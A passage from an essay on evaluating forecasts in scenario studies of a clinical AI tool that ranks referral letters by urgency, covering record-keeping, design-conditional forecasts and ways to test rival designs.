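- the evidence behind the forecast, and a rival forecast made without the interviews
- the measured result, who checked it and how
- every forecast from cancelled projects, with the reason nobody could test it

Recording the measured result, and not just "yes" or "no", is important because it can help explain an error. Suppose clinicians opened the letter in 38% of disagreements. The team had calculated a rate of 73% from the interviews, assuming that clinicians always acted as they said they would and that a quarter of sessions were rushed. If a quarter of sessions were in fact rushed, clinicians followed through about 52% of the time (38/73). But if 60% were rushed, their stated intentions implied a rate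 of 58%, and they followed through about 65% of the time (38/58). In that case, part of the error came from the team's assumption about how many sessions would be rushed, not from what clinicians said about themselves.

### When the study changes the design

A good scenario study often leads a team to change the tool, so its forecasts about the old design go untested. Critics can object that the method could never build a record of accuracy if its forecasts go untested whenever a study is useful.

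The team can avoid most of this problem by making its forecasts conditional on the design. It needs an outcome that exists in every version, such as whether clinicians correct the tool's dangerous mistakes:

| Invented design | Forecast for the first three months | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: a button opens the letter | Clinicians correct at least half of the wrong "routine" rankings of urgent letters | 0.4 |
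| Version B: the screen shows the whole letter | The same | 0.6 |

If the hospital builds version B, the team scores the second forecast and marks the first as void, meaning neither right nor wrong. The team can get the result by auditing letters ranked "routine".

Researchers have to state exactly which design each forecast covers. A forecast about how often Penda's clinicians would ask for advice would have become void in January 2025, when the tool began to check every visit automatically. Smaller changes matter too, because they can alter how many alerts the same model produces. In early tests of the automatic version, Korom and colleagues found that the tool gave too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda changed the tool's instructions to make it more lenient. Vasey and colleagues accept such changes during early live studies if researchers make them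 safely and report them openly. When a change affects a forecast, the team should close that forecast and write a new one before seeing any new results.

Conditional forecasts don't fully answer the objection, because the hospital will usually build only the version with the better forecast. The record will then contain few tests of designs the team expected to fail, and the claim that version B is better than version A, which was the reason for the change, will remain untested. If both versions seem safe, the hospital can randomly assign half of the clinicians to each and score both forecasts. If the team thinks version A is dangerous, it can compare the two in a simulation with old letters, where a missed error can't delay anyone's appointment.
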